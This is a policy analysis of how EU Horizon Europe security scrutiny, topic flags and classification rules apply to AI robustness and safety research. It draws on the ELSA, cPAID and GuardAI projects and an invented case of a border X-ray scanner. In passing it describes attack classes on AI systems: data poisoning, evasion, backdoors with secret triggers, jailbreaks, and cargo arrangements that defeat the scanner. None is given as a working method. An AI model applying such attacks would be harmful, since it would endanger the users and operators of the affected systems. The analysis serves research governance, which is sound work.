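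If the experts' review delayed signature, Cluster 3 (civil security) should have been slow between the result and the signature, because most of its proposals probably go to the experts. That stage took 127 days, slightly less than for the six clusters together. Health projects, which rarely have flagged topics, took 123 days, and hardly any grants in either cluster met the 91-day target. Since Horizon 2020, the time from result to signature had grown by only 19 days in civil security, compared with 43 days in the clusters as a whole.

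These comparisons make it less likely that the experts' review is a major cause of delay, but they do not rule it out. In Horizon 2020, civil security grants already took about a month longer than comparable grants, so something about the field takes extra time, although many of their topics also went through scrutiny then. Consortium size is an unlikely explanation, because Cluster 3 projects averaged 16.7 participants, the same as projects on climate, energy and transport. Nearly all of the extra time in Cluster 3 came before applicants received their results, but part of the experts' review would fall in that period if the experts sometimes start before the result letters go out.

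A few very long delays can also be hard to see in an average. If 39 of the 54 signed grants were on time, the other 15 must have taken at least 312 days on average for the overall average to be 262. A security review that passes most projects quickly but delays a few, for example because a partner needs a clearance, would produce this pattern, and so would a dispute over the status of a British partner.

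The study gives several possible reasons for the slower grants, mostly from REA. Grant preparation had become more complex. Some countries had not yet signed the agreements to join the programme, so projects had to adjust their budgets and tasks to each partner's status. The new requirement for gender equality plans added steps. The programme had started late, the agencies were still dealing with the effects of the pandemic on older projects, and there were problems with British and Swiss partners after Brexit.

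The security check is not among these reasons. This is weak evidence that it does not regularly delay grants, since REA staff would have noticed if it did. But the listed reasons are only possible contributors, and the study does not estimate how many days each one added. To measure the check's effect, the Commission would have to compare projects in the same cluster that went to the experts with those that did not, using the dates each case was sent out and returned.

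### What participants say about the burden

Between May and July 2023, the evaluators also surveyed grant winners about administration in general, but not about the security check. In the three clusters they studied, which cover health, culture and civil security, 497 of 956 respondents (52%) agreed that the administrative and legal requirements for granting procedures were proportionate, and about 24% disagreed. The text of the study gives the share who agreed as 57%, which does not match these counts.

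Cluster 3 participants, the group most likely to face security paperwork, were the most satisfied, which suggests that the paperwork was not a heavy burden. In that cluster, 67% called the requirements proportionate and 14% disagreed, compared with 47% and 26% in health. Among participants with experience of Horizon 2020, about 46% of those in Cluster 3 found grant preparation simpler in the new programme and 8% disagreed. Across the programme, 39% found it simpler.

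This result warrants caution because only 167 people from Cluster 3 answered the question about proportionality, and all of them had won funding. Winning tends to improve people's opinion of a procedure, and the survey could not include anyone whose proposal the Commission had rejected on security grounds. Many respondents probably came from police forces, security companies and specialist institutes that were used to handling restricted information. A university AI group facing security requirements for the first time might find the same paperwork much harder.

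Across the programme, 68% of winners agreed that the time up to signature was adequate, and the figure was above 66% in each of the three clusters. When the evaluators asked Cluster 3 participants about difficulties in preparing proposals, they mostly mentioned British partners, whose status in the programme was unsettled until September 2023. Some consortia had to remove these partners, and others worried about the effect on their budgets.

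The survey also found that the typical coordinator of a consortium spent 36 to 45 working days on a proposal, and the typical partner spent 16 to 25. Answering "no" to every security question adds a few minutes to this. An applicant who answers "yes" to any of them must also write an explanation of up to about two pages, which might take a day or two if the partners already understand the risk. Working out whether a risk exists could take longer, but this step is the most likely to improve safety.

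After signature, a typical partner in a consortium spent 6–10% of the project budget on administration, and coordinators spent somewhat more. The evaluators found no difference between parts of the programme. If security deliverables and advisory boards were very expensive, administrative spending should have been higher in Cluster 3. But the projects were at an early stage, and none in Cluster 3 had finished, so respondents were partly guessing at future costs.

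Security concerns may discourage applicants from getting help with their proposals. Of 61 Cluster 3 applicants who answered a question about such help, 28 (46%) had received none, compared with 29% across all six clusters. Only eight had used a consultancy. The evaluators suggest that applicants were reluctant to share sensitive information with outsiders, but the sample is too small to be strong evidence. Applicants who used the free advice of their national contact points succeeded more often than those who did not, but this may be because better-organised teams are more likely to ask for advice.

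### Whether the results reach their users

The time and paperwork are easier to justify if restricted results still reach the people who need them. The EU has funded civil security research for about 20 years, and the Commission published a study reviewing it in 2025. In the 2024 evaluation, participants in security projects linked the use of results mainly to who was in the consortium and what funding was available afterwards. Those from Horizon 2020 projects thought it critical to have practitioners, such as police officers or border guards, as formal partners from an early stage. They also wanted more help turning prototypes that work in realistic tests into finished products. They found the rules of some existing EU schemes for this too strict, for example because only small and medium-sized companies were eligible.

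Nine coordinators of Cluster 3 projects said that their calls' requirement to include end users from different member states led to a significant exchange of information among those users. The requirement may also make secrecy less of a hindrance, because a police force that joins as a partner can use a tool labelled SEN without asking for special permission.

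## AI safety projects with and without a security flag

The European Commission does not break down its security checks by field, so its reports give no figure for AI. Its work programmes show which topics it flagged in advance. The 2021–2027 work programmes for Cluster 3 contain five topics mainly about AI and security, and the Commission flagged four of them. Two of the five are mainly about protecting AI systems themselves, the closest match to AI safety research, and the Commission flagged one of those two.

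### The AI topics and their flags

A flagged topic carries a standard warning, which currently says that some activities "may involve using classified background and/or producing security-sensitive results". The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2021-2022* (2021) lists this warning among the eligibility conditions. The later editions, *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2023-2024* (2022), *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2025* and *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025), give it its own row in the table of conditions.

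| Call year | Topic | Cluster | Budget | Projects expected | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AI for cybersecurity reinforcement | 3 | €11 million | 3 | Yes |
| 2023 | Security of robust AI systems | 3 | €12 million | 2 | No |
| 2025 | Generative AI for Cybersecurity applications | 3 | €40 million | 3 | Yes |
| 2026 | Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems (SecureAI) | 3 | €21.2 million | 4–5 | Yes |
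| 2027 | Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity applications | 3 | €24.8 million | 5–6 | Yes |
| 2021 | European Network of AI Excellence Centres | 4 | Not on CORDIS | Not on CORDIS | Not on CORDIS |
| 2024 | Explainable and Robust AI | 4 | Not on CORDIS | Not on CORDIS | Not on CORDIS |

The four flagged topics account for €97 million of the €109 million in the Cluster 3 rows, or 89%, and should fund 15 to 17 projects. The unflagged topic was expected to fund two. However, three of the flagged topics are mainly about using AI to defend computer networks, although each also covers attacks that use AI or target it. Counting only "Security of robust AI systems" and SecureAI lowers the flagged share of the money to 64%.

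Most of the flagged projects do not exist yet. The SecureAI call closed on 15 September 2026, so applicants should get results in early 2027, and the 2027 call opens in March. These two topics account for 9 to 11 of the 15 to 17 flagged projects.

The count leaves out Cluster 4 because CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, does not show whether those topics have a security flag. Pages such as CORDIS's *Security of robust AI systems* give a topic's scope but omit the budget and the special conditions, where a flag would appear. CORDIS also lists a topic with almost the same text as the 2024 topic in DevelopmentAid's call notice, *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*, but with a different topic number, so the table includes only one entry for the two.

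The count also omits broader topics in which AI is one of several technologies, such as a 2026 topic on criminal misuse of emerging technologies. It excludes basic research that scientists propose themselves, because that research has no set subject for the Commission to flag. The "No" for 2023 comes from the December 2022 edition, which the Commission could have amended before the call closed in November 2023.

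### Why similar topics get different flags

The flag on the 2021 topic is easy to justify from its text. The European Commission wanted projects to increase knowledge of how attackers might use AI. It also wanted systems that could respond to attacks on their own, partly by finding vulnerabilities in other machines and deciding which to attack and when. Such a system, if it worked, would also be a hacking tool.

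"Security of robust AI systems" has a shorter and more defensive description. Its projects were meant to develop AI that resists adversarial attacks (inputs or data designed to make a model fail) and to do work that could lead to certification. But researchers can only measure resistance by attacking the system, so these projects were likely to produce attacks too. If the Commission had flagged topics by their possible results, it could reasonably have flagged this one.

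SecureAI, three years later, covers many of the same topics. Its projects should harden models against adversarial attacks and detect tampered training data. It also covers hidden backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger, and "private AI" that governments and companies can run on site. Government users might bring restricted information into a project, which would be a good reason for a flag.

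Other cybersecurity topics changed in the same way, so the government users probably don't fully explain the change. The Commission used the title "Approaches and tools for security in software and hardware development and assessment" for a topic in 2024 and again in 2026. In 2024 it offered €32 million and asked for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, but it didn't flag the topic until the 2026 version. Topics on privacy technology had no flag in 2021 or 2023, but the Commission flagged one in 2025.

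Only one of the five topics in the 2023 and 2024 cybersecurity calls had a flag, but all nine in the 2025 and 2026 calls did. Around the same time, the European Commission handed management of these calls to the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, an EU body in Bucharest. The work programmes give no reason for the additional flags. The Commission may have started to flag whole calls as a precaution, or officials may have become more worried about cybersecurity research in general. Either way, the flag on SecureAI is weak evidence that anyone judged AI robustness research more hazardous in 2026 than in 2023.

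The year of the call therefore seems to matter more than the technical subject. Misiak's remark that most Cluster 3 topics are flagged is also of limited use to AI researchers, because it fits the cybersecurity topics of 2025 and 2026 but would have misled someone who applied in 2023.

### ELSA

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) was a Cluster 4 research network built on ELLIS, an older European network of machine-learning researchers. According to the University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project*, it received €7,434,058.75 from the EU under the 2021 topic on AI excellence centres and ran from September 2022 to August 2026. The last 12 months were an extension, announced in the Computer Vision Center's *European Research Network of Excellence “ELSA” Extended until August 2026* (2025). The UK and Switzerland added about €2.5 million to the EU funding, according to ELLIS's *10 million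 euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022).

ELSA had 26 member institutions. Its CORDIS record lists a coordinator in Saarbrücken, Germany, 18 other participants, and seven British and Swiss partners. Most of the money funded fundamental research in three areas: technical robustness and safety, methods that protect privacy, and human oversight. The network also set three "grand challenges", which it studied in health, autonomous driving, robotics, cybersecurity, multimedia and document processing.

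The three challenges differ in how hazardous their results are likely to be. One was to guarantee robustness. Researchers choose a limit, ε, on how much an attacker can change an input, x, and then try to prove that the model gives the same answer for every altered input x′ within a distance ε of x. Such a proof rules out a class of attacks, so it is fairly safe to publish. An attacker can learn from it where the guarantee stops, but still has to find a larger change that works.

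Another challenge was to let many organisations train a model together without pooling their data. For example, ten hospitals could each train a copy of a model on their own patient records and send only the changes in the model's settings to a central server, which would combine them. The records would stay in the hospitals, but one dishonest participant could send false changes that corrupted the shared model. To test a defence, researchers have to design such changes themselves, and an attack that worked well could be misused against a real system.

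The last challenge was to keep people in meaningful control of decisions that AI systems help to make. This work seems the least likely to interest national security experts, although someone could use a study of how operators come to trust a faulty system to exploit that trust.

ELSA had produced more than 200 open-access publications by April 2026, about 80% of them in leading venues (ELSA, 2026). That is more than one a week over the life of the project. National experts who examined the proposal before the grant could not have known what each paper would contain, so any protection had to come from general rules or from the researchers' own judgement.

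The count does not separate attacks from defences. It very likely includes some attack methods, because papers on machine learning security often describe an attack in detail and then test a defence against it. Other public outputs include ELSA's *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), a 52-page research agenda, and CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a summary of the first 18 months.

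The network also set up a public benchmark platform, which ELSA advertises on its home page. A benchmark lets different teams test their models on the same tasks. A robustness benchmark needs attacks as well as ordinary test data. The organisers can release the attacks so that anyone can reproduce the scores, or keep them on a server and run them on submitted models. Keeping them on a server makes them harder to misuse, but outsiders then find it harder to judge whether the attacks were strong enough for a good score to show robustness.

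ELSA's main CORDIS record does not list the project's deliverables or their labels, so it does not show whether any were restricted. The long list of publications does not show this either, because a project can publish 200 papers and still keep a report on a partner's vulnerable product within the consortium.

### cPAID and GuardAI

Two projects fit the unflagged Cluster 3 topic "Security of robust AI systems", which was expected to fund two. Both come from the 2023 cybersecurity call, and CORDIS lists both as "research and innovation actions". This topic was the only one in that call to offer that type of grant.

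cPAID is developing a cloud-based system to protect AI applications from two kinds of attack, according to CORDIS. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the model learns a mistake. For instance, a spam filter might learn to accept any message that contains a certain phrase. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input after the model is already in use, as in the X-ray scanner example.

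cPAID combines several defences, including adversarial training, which retrains a model on attacked examples, and feature reduction, which removes information the model does not need and so leaves an attacker fewer things to manipulate. The project also plans to assess the risks and vulnerabilities of AI systems, gather information about threats, and test its methods in real applications. It will use this work to write guidelines for assessing a model's resistance to attack, in the hope that they will lead to certification schemes.

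These results need different treatment. The guidelines will have little effect on certification unless other people can read them. Defence software is usually safe to share, although an attacker with a copy can practise against it. An assessment that names a flaw in a system a company still uses is much more sensitive, at least until the company fixes the flaw.

cPAID has 18 organisations in 13 countries, with a coordinator in Luxembourg. At least eight are small or medium-sized companies, compared with three in ELSA. A security company has commercial reasons to keep its code and test results private, so a higher share of SEN deliverables in cPAID than in ELSA would not prove that its research was more dangerous. As with ELSA, the main CORDIS record does not list deliverables or labels, and it does not mention any published attack code or benchmark.

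GuardAI is a project on "edge" AI, which runs on or close to a device rather than in a distant data centre. According to CORDIS, it covers drones, connected and autonomous vehicles, and the outer parts of communication networks. It aims to develop attack-resistant algorithms and standard criteria for evaluating them. The project involves government agencies as well as researchers and companies.

Much of this could also be useful to an army, although GuardAI can satisfy the civil-applications rule. Its subject is at least as sensitive as some of the privacy technology the Commission flagged in 2025.

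Neither project went to the national experts automatically, and the CORDIS records do not show whether DG HOME referred either of them. Both teams could reasonably have answered "yes" on misuse.

### Whether the cluster makes a difference

ELSA and cPAID both study how to make machine learning resist attack, and ELSA's applications included cybersecurity. If the flag depended mainly on the cluster, cPAID, the Cluster 3 project, should have been checked more strictly, but its topic had no flag. ELSA, the Cluster 4 project, was either treated the same, if its topic also had no flag, or checked more strictly, if it had one. The pair therefore does not support the idea that Cluster 3 is always stricter with AI research.

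The answer may be different for projects that apply now. If the cPAID team submitted the same plan under SecureAI and it scored well enough for funding, the experts would examine it whatever the team wrote on the form. If another team submitted the same research, with the same hazards, to an unflagged Cluster 4 topic, it could avoid the experts by answering "no", unless someone at the granting authority objected.

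The 2021–2022 work programme states that cybersecurity is not limited to Cluster 3, and it told applicants under the flagged AI topic to plan joint activities with Cluster 4 projects. This could be difficult for a Cluster 3 team with a restricted attack tool, because its Cluster 4 counterparts would be outside the consortium and might expect to publish the joint work.

It may also be fair to treat the clusters differently, because Cluster 3 projects often involve police forces, border guards or operators of power and water systems, who bring confidential information. An attack on a standard public photo dataset is less sensitive than the same attack on a scanner at a named airport. But neither cPAID's topic nor SecureAI requires a police force or an infrastructure operator to take part, so this reason applies to only some of the projects.

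### Which countries can take part

The three most recent AI topics in Cluster 3 also restrict who can apply. Article 22(5) of the Horizon Europe regulation allows such limits where the EU's strategic interests or security are at stake. The European Commission cites this article for SecureAI and the 2027 topic, and admits only organisations in EU member states and associated countries (non-EU countries that have joined the programme, such as Norway). It also bars organisations in these countries if a government or company from elsewhere controls them. The 2025 topic on generative AI has the same conditions, so they apply to €86 million of the €109 million.

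These limits are separate from the security flag, even though the three topics have both. The 2021 AI topic had a flag but no special limit on countries. A 2024 topic on post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers) had a limit on countries but no flag.

Limits on who can take part are also stricter for AI than for some code-breaking research. In the 2025 call, the European Commission asked for new ways to attack encryption under its topic on the security of post-quantum cryptography. It opened that topic to members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that includes the United States and Japan. In the same call, it excluded organisations from OECD countries outside the programme from its generative AI topic, although most of the examples in that topic were defensive tools.

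Industrial policy may explain some of this difference. Applicants under the generative AI topic had to show how they would foster EU technology, and a large American company could have taken much of the benefit. If that was the reason, the limit is weak evidence of how dangerous the Commission thought the results might be.

Many widely used models come from American companies, whose European subsidiaries cannot join a SecureAI project because they are foreign-controlled. An AI safety team that finds a way to plant a backdoor in one of these models therefore cannot have the developer as a partner, which makes it more important to arrange in advance how to share SEN findings outside the consortium.

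While the research is under way, the limit keeps a hostile state from joining through a university or company it controls, and so from seeing unpublished attacks and the names of vulnerable systems. But it has no effect on publication. Without a restriction on the deliverable, a consortium made up entirely of European organisations could publish its attack code online.

It can also keep out useful partners. ELSA's seven British and Swiss institutions took part with money from their own governments, before either country had settled its status in Horizon Europe. They would probably have been ineligible under the 2025 topic's conditions.

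### The argument over flagging by topic

The best argument for flags is that they do not depend on applicants to report themselves. The Commission decides once for each topic, and staff at the granting authorities do not have to spot the hazard in a long technical proposal.

Applicants to a flagged topic also know before they start writing that they will need a security section, so they have time to look for a partner with experience of classified information, set aside money for a security officer, and identify people outside the consortium who will need the results. A team that learns of these requirements during grant preparation has only a few months to change its budget and partners.

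Flags work especially well when the sensitive material comes from a project's partners. For example, the Commission flagged a 2024 topic on analysing infrastructure data in real time, which required at least three infrastructure operators to take part. Officials could tell in advance that such a project might handle details of weaknesses in power or water networks, even if its analytical methods were routine.

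The hazard of AI robustness research is harder to predict, because much of it comes from what the researchers discover. A team may spend two years on small improvements to a defence and then find an attack that works on every major model. The topic's wording would be the same in either case. Officials had to decide on the flags in the 2026–2027 work programme before the Commission adopted it in December 2025. The last AI topic closes in September 2027, and its projects will probably start in 2028, more than two years after that decision.

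A single flag can also cover very different projects. The 2025 generative AI topic included tools to reverse-engineer malware (take it apart to see how it works) and tools to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act and cybersecurity laws. A malware project could produce something criminals would want, while a compliance project might handle no information more sensitive than company paperwork. The experts have to review both kinds of project if the proposals score well enough for funding.

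Failing to flag a risky topic is more worrying than flagging a safe one. The robust AI topic of 2023 and the software vulnerability topic of 2024 were both likely to produce attacks, and neither had a flag. Researchers could also avoid a review, and perhaps the limits on foreign partners, by moving their idea from a flagged topic to an unflagged one. There is no public evidence that teams do this, but they have an incentive to, and CORDIS does not record their reasons for choosing a topic.

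On balance, it seems better to flag any topic that invites attacks on AI systems, including in Cluster 4. An unnecessary flag creates extra work for the experts and requires applicants to complete a security section, but the available data on waiting times do not suggest that this causes long delays. Without a flag, the check depends on applicants' self-reporting.

That argument is weaker for a large, open network such as ELSA. Experts who saw only its proposal might ask for a few sensible precautions, or might restrict whole areas of work because they could not tell which papers would be hazardous. Broad restrictions would have made much of ELSA's research harder for other teams to check and use. A flag on such a topic would be more useful if the experts limited specific outputs, such as working attack code for systems now in use, and left the rest open.

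## How a grant handles EU classified information

The national experts who review a Horizon Europe proposal can require the project to classify some of its results. Martínez-Garcia explains in *Security Scrutiny and Classified Information in Horizon Europe proposals* that classification normally affects individual deliverables rather than the whole project.

Four European Commission decisions contain the rules. Decision 2015/444 defines EU classified information (EUCI) and sets minimum standards for protecting it. *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2019/1961* covers the daily handling of CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET documents, and *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2019/1962* covers RESTRICTED ones. *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2021/259* applies these standards to grants and includes model contract terms. The Commission wrote the two 2019 decisions for its own departments, but a classified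 grant binds researchers to them too.

Some EU bodies have their own security rules. Those of the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, which manages the newer AI topics in Cluster 3, apply to anyone with access to the information it handles (ECCC, 2025). The European Commission proposed a single regulation for all EU institutions in 2022 (*Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)119*, 2022), but the Council of the EU was still revising the part on classified computer systems in March 2026 (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

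### The four levels

The European Commission's *Basic Principles and Minimum Standards*, the first chapter of Decision 2015/444, defines each classification level by the harm that unauthorised disclosure could cause.

| Level | Possible harm to the EU or a member state | Clearances needed in a grant |
|---|---|---|
| TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave prejudice to essential interests | Not allowed in grants |
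| SECRET | Serious harm to essential interests | Facility and personnel |
| CONFIDENTIAL | Harm to essential interests | Facility and personnel |
| RESTRICTED | Disadvantage to interests | Usually none |

The European Commission's 2019 decision on the two middle levels gives more concrete tests than these definitions. A document must be at least CONFIDENTIAL if its disclosure could facilitate serious crime, endanger someone's security or liberty, or substantially undermine the finances of major organisations. It must be at least SECRET if disclosure could directly threaten life or raise international tensions.

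Read literally, the crime test could cover a lot of AI security research, since a reliable jailbreak might help a fraud gang. But the information must also meet the general definition of EUCI, so its disclosure has to harm the interests of the EU or a member state. Fraud against private individuals may not count as such harm. Two careful officials could therefore disagree about whether to classify the same attack.

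The European Commission's *Industrial Security*, the sixth chapter of Decision 2015/444, bans TOP SECRET work under every Commission grant and contract. Misiak's explanation is that such information is too sensitive to fund under Horizon Europe. There is also a practical obstacle, because the chapter's clearances for companies and universities stop at SECRET, so the Commission would have no standard way to confirm that a laboratory could protect anything higher.

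### Background, foreground and SEN

Classified background is information that was already classified before the project used it, such as a police force's assessment of smuggling methods. It may carry an EU, national or international marking. Classified foreground is information that the project produces and has to classify, such as a report on how well a new scanner detects those methods.

Whether information is background or foreground determines who controls it. The originator, meaning the authority under which the information was created, decides who may receive it and whether its classification level can change. For background, the originator is the government or organisation that classified it, and the project needs its authorisation. For foreground, it is normally the Commission, even if a doctoral student made the discovery and wrote it up. Under the model terms in the European Commission's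 2021 decision, researchers need written consent to use such material outside the grant, so a university team could need permission to base its next project on a weakness it found.

Information that is sensitive for security reasons (SEN) is not EU classified information. Everyone in the consortium may normally see a SEN deliverable, but partners may see a classified one only if the project has listed them as authorised. *Information on Security Issues* (2022), the European Commission's template for a project's security section, also treats the two separately. For SEN material, the project states who leads the deliverable, when it is due and which outside organisations may have it. The template does not require security clearances or officially approved computers for SEN, although the experts can add their own measures.

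### The security aspects letter and the classification guide

A consortium first sees most of these rules in the security aspects letter, a set of special conditions that becomes part of the grant agreement. Applicants specify which partners need clearances and which agreements with non-EU countries apply, but may not change the rest of the text. Serious failure to comply can be grounds for ending the grant. The letter also refers to the Horizon Europe Programme Security Instruction, which sets common procedures for all classified projects in the programme.

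The security classification guide is an appendix to the letter, with one table for background and one for foreground. The background table names each document's originator and gives the reference number of the permission to use it. The foreground table lists each classified deliverable, its level, its date and everyone allowed to work on or read it. Applicants propose a level, and the experts fix it in their report during grant preparation. The granting authority must approve the guide before signing.

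The foreground table also gives each organisation a role. A "reader only" can see the deliverable but does not write it, which would suit the manufacturer of a vulnerable product. A "blind contributor" supplies material but may not see the finished deliverable. For example, a university could write software that alters images and give it to a cleared company, which would run it against a real border scanner without telling the university which attacks worked.

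Different parts of one deliverable can have different classification levels, so a project can keep a sensitive annex separate from a harmless main text. Under European Commission rules, a collection of documents may also need more protection than any single document in it. For example, ten separate notes on a scanner's errors might reveal little, but a table combining them could show a smuggler the best way to get past it.

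### Clearances

A facility security clearance is a national authority's confirmation that an organisation can protect classified information up to a given level. A personnel security clearance confirms that a named person may access it. Both are required for information classified CONFIDENTIAL or SECRET. Cleared staff must also need the information for their work, attend a briefing and acknowledge their responsibilities.

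EU rules do not normally require a facility or personnel clearance for RESTRICTED information, but some national laws do. The European Commission's 2021 decision lists seven countries that require a facility clearance at this level: Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovakia and Slovenia. The Netherlands requires one only for defence-related grants. Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg also require personnel clearances. A Danish university could therefore need clearances for a RESTRICTED report that its German partner could handle without any.

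A partner that needs a facility clearance asks the granting authority to start the process, and the Commission's security authority contacts the national authority. The national authority should reply within ten working days, but it may reply only that the partner has no clearance yet. The partner applies directly to its national authority for personnel clearances.

Applicants without a facility clearance can submit a proposal if they do not need CONFIDENTIAL or SECRET documents to write it. But if the project requires facility clearances, the Commission cannot sign the grant agreement until a national authority has confirmed at least one partner's clearance. The others need theirs before they begin their classified work.

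The 2021 decision sets no time limit for granting a clearance, but it requires the Commission to check the status of outside reviewers, and start vetting them if necessary, at least six months before their contracts begin. Successful applicants have about three months between their result and the planned signature date. If vetting an organisation takes as long as vetting a reviewer, a consortium that had no cleared partner when it applied would probably sign late.

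Employing staff from outside the EU may be another difficulty for AI groups, which often recruit internationally. If a university wants to give a non-EU citizen a post with access to CONFIDENTIAL or SECRET information, it has to start the clearance procedure under the national law that applies where the person will access the information. A laboratory with the right expertise might be unable to let some of its best researchers work on the task.

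### The security officer and the advisory board

The project security officer makes sure that partners handle EU classified information (EUCI) correctly, and a consortium needs only one. A project that uses or produces EUCI also needs a security advisory board. The board must have an odd number of members, at least three, drawn from users of the results and outside reviewers. Throughout the project, they check the deliverables for sensitive information and propose changes to the level of protection. The officer and the board members need the appropriate clearances.

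The board is especially useful for AI robustness research, whose hazards are hard to predict. The European Commission's template asks for members who know the security issues in the project's field. A retired border guard could judge whether smugglers would use a weakness, but might not realise that the same attack would work on other manufacturers' scanners. An AI project needs at least one member who understands machine learning well enough to recognise this, but such people may be hard to find with a clearance.

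### Storage, transport and computers

Physical security is fairly simple at the RESTRICTED level. Researchers keep documents in locked office furniture, carry them in an opaque envelope and destroy them so that nobody can reconstruct them. They can also send documents by post or commercial courier.

CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET documents belong in a security container or strong room inside a secured area. Staff register each document when it arrives and when it leaves, and may not email it or print it on an ordinary printer. Anyone who carries one by hand needs two layers of packaging, a lockable briefcase or similar container, and a courier certificate.

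The computer rules are a bigger obstacle for AI research, even at RESTRICTED. A system that handles RESTRICTED information needs accreditation, which is formal approval that it is secure enough. The organisation's own security officer can give this approval where national law allows. The European Commission's minimum requirements include a controlled area for the equipment, a log of every access, a vulnerability scan at least once a quarter, and a password-protected screen lock after 15 minutes of inactivity. Staff may not use their own devices. They need special permission for remote access, and they need a risk assessment before they connect the system to the internet or any other unapproved network.

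University AI groups commonly run experiments on rented cloud servers or on a shared cluster that hundreds of people may use from home, and neither would easily meet these requirements. The rules cover all the equipment that handles the information, so securing the final report is not enough if the results that make it sensitive are still on the cluster. Classification at CONFIDENTIAL or SECRET applies from the moment someone produces the information, including in notes and drafts. A log file that records which altered images fooled a scanner might therefore need protection weeks before anyone starts writing the deliverable.

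These two levels also require stricter technical standards. Systems may need shielding against TEMPEST attacks, in which an eavesdropper reconstructs data from the electromagnetic signals equipment emits. For a small robustness project, building a shielded facility could easily cost more than the experiments.

### Partners outside the EU

A partner from a non-EU country can work with EU classified information only if that country has a security of information agreement with the EU or a similar administrative arrangement with the Commission. The same applies to subcontractors, who also need the granting authority's written approval.

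The European Commission's 2022 template lists agreements with 12 countries, including Norway, Switzerland, Israel, Ukraine and the United States, and notes that another with the United Kingdom would apply once in force. According to Martínez-Garcia, partners from countries without an agreement can join the project if they stay away from the classified parts.

An agreement does not make a country's organisations eligible for a particular topic. American companies could in principle receive EUCI, but the Commission excludes them from the SecureAI topic on separate grounds. This could be a problem if a project found a serious weakness in an American model and the experts wanted to classify the finding. The developer would need the Commission's consent to receive the report, and a facility clearance if the level was CONFIDENTIAL or above. Users would remain exposed until these steps were complete.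 A SEN label would usually be a better choice for a flaw in a commercial model, because the project could name the developer as an authorised recipient without them.

### How the guidance applies to AI

In July 2021, the Commission issued its guidance on classifying information in Horizon Europe projects, and the national experts follow it. AI is not among the seven sensitive subjects in Martínez-Garcia's slides, and the slides give no AI examples.

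An applicant can still place an AI result by matching the system's use to one of those subjects and the finding to the closest type of result on the slides, such as a vulnerability assessment. The placements below are inferences from the slides and the definitions of harm.

| AI result | Closest subject | Closest type of result | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses of a scanner in use at a border | Border security | Vulnerability assessment | RESTRICTED or CONFIDENTIAL |
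| Ways to avoid a police camera-tracking system | Intelligent surveillance | Vulnerability assessment | SEN or RESTRICTED |
| A general jailbreak for public chatbots | Digital security | Vulnerability assessment | SEN |
| Detailed tests of a model's help with chemical weapons | Explosives and weapons of mass destruction | Capability assessment, loosely | SEN or higher |
| A proof that a classifier resists small changes to its input | Digital security | None | Public |

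This method works best for an AI system with one known use. It helps much less with a general attack that defeats scanners, chatbots and medical software, because each application falls under a different subject and possibly a different classification level. The experts could classify the attack by its most dangerous use, but that would also keep it from hospitals that need to protect their software.

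The boundary between SEN and EUCI is also unclear. Misiak treats weaknesses in existing systems as sensitive for security reasons, but Martínez-Garcia includes vulnerability assessments among the results that projects may have to classify. A report on a border scanner's weaknesses fits both descriptions, so its level depends on how much harm the details could cause.

### A report on a border scanner

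In this invented example, a university, a scanner manufacturer and a border police force test an AI system that examines X-ray images of lorries and alerts officers to hidden people. It finds 92% of them in ordinary loads, but only 40% when the surrounding cargo has a certain density and arrangement. The partners want to give the police and the manufacturer a full report and publish a second version for other researchers.

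| | Full report | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | The materials and arrangement that hide a person | Some loads reduce detection |
| Test results | Detection rate for each load and software version | The average fall across all tests |
| Places affected | Crossings that use the vulnerable version | No locations |
| Repair | Alert settings and images used for retraining | Retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy |
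| Material for other teams | Images from working scanners | Code and images for an unrelated public dataset |

The full report is a vulnerability assessment in border security. RESTRICTED would be a reasonable level for a list of general weaknesses, since Martínez-Garcia's example for that level is information that could make it harder to maintain the effectiveness or security of a state's forces. But a trafficking gang could use this report as instructions, so it should probably be CONFIDENTIAL under the European Commission's crime test. If the same method also hid explosives, the experts might consider SECRET because of the direct threat to life.

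The team should plan the two versions as separate deliverables. Under the 2019 decision, an extract from a classified document keeps that document's classification level unless the originator has assigned it a lower one or marked it as unclassified. The team therefore cannot delete the most sensitive pages and put the rest online. They need a version that the Commission has approved, or one they have written from material that was never classified. They should also check it against the project's other publications, because a press release naming the test site could reveal the location they left out.

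Other researchers can learn from the public version that cargo can affect this kind of scanner, but they cannot check the 40% figure or test the repair. The police and the manufacturer can do both with the full report. The full report would also help other scanner companies, and the project could propose them as "reader only" organisations if they have the necessary clearances.

### Options for a university without clearances

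The university's obligations depend on the classification level. If the full report is RESTRICTED, most EU countries would let the university work on it without clearances, but the university would still need a security officer, trained staff, locked storage and an accredited computer. An isolated machine in a locked room might be enough for writing the report, though probably not for training a large model. If the report is CONFIDENTIAL, the university cannot keep it on its premises without a facility clearance, and every researcher who reads it needs a personnel clearance.

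The university can apply for these clearances, which makes sense if it expects to do more work of this kind. For a single task, it would often be easier to move the sensitive experiments to the manufacturer, if the manufacturer already has a clearance. The European Commission's template allows cleared staff from an organisation without a facility clearance to work at a partner that has one. Two university researchers could obtain personnel clearances and run the tests at the manufacturer's site. This keeps the people who understand the attack involved, and the university does not have to build a secured area. It may not work everywhere, because some countries require a facility clearance before they clear staff. The manufacturer also has an interest in making its product look good, so the police should have access to the raw results.

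The European Commission's model text for calls lists other possible security measures, including a fake scenario, less detail and a ban on using classified information. With a fake scenario, the university would invent a border crossing and test a scanner model trained on public images. This removes the real locations, software and alert settings, so it protects the police force's operational information well. It protects less well against misuse of the method, because an attack developed on one model often works on a similar one, and the invented load could also get past the real scanner.

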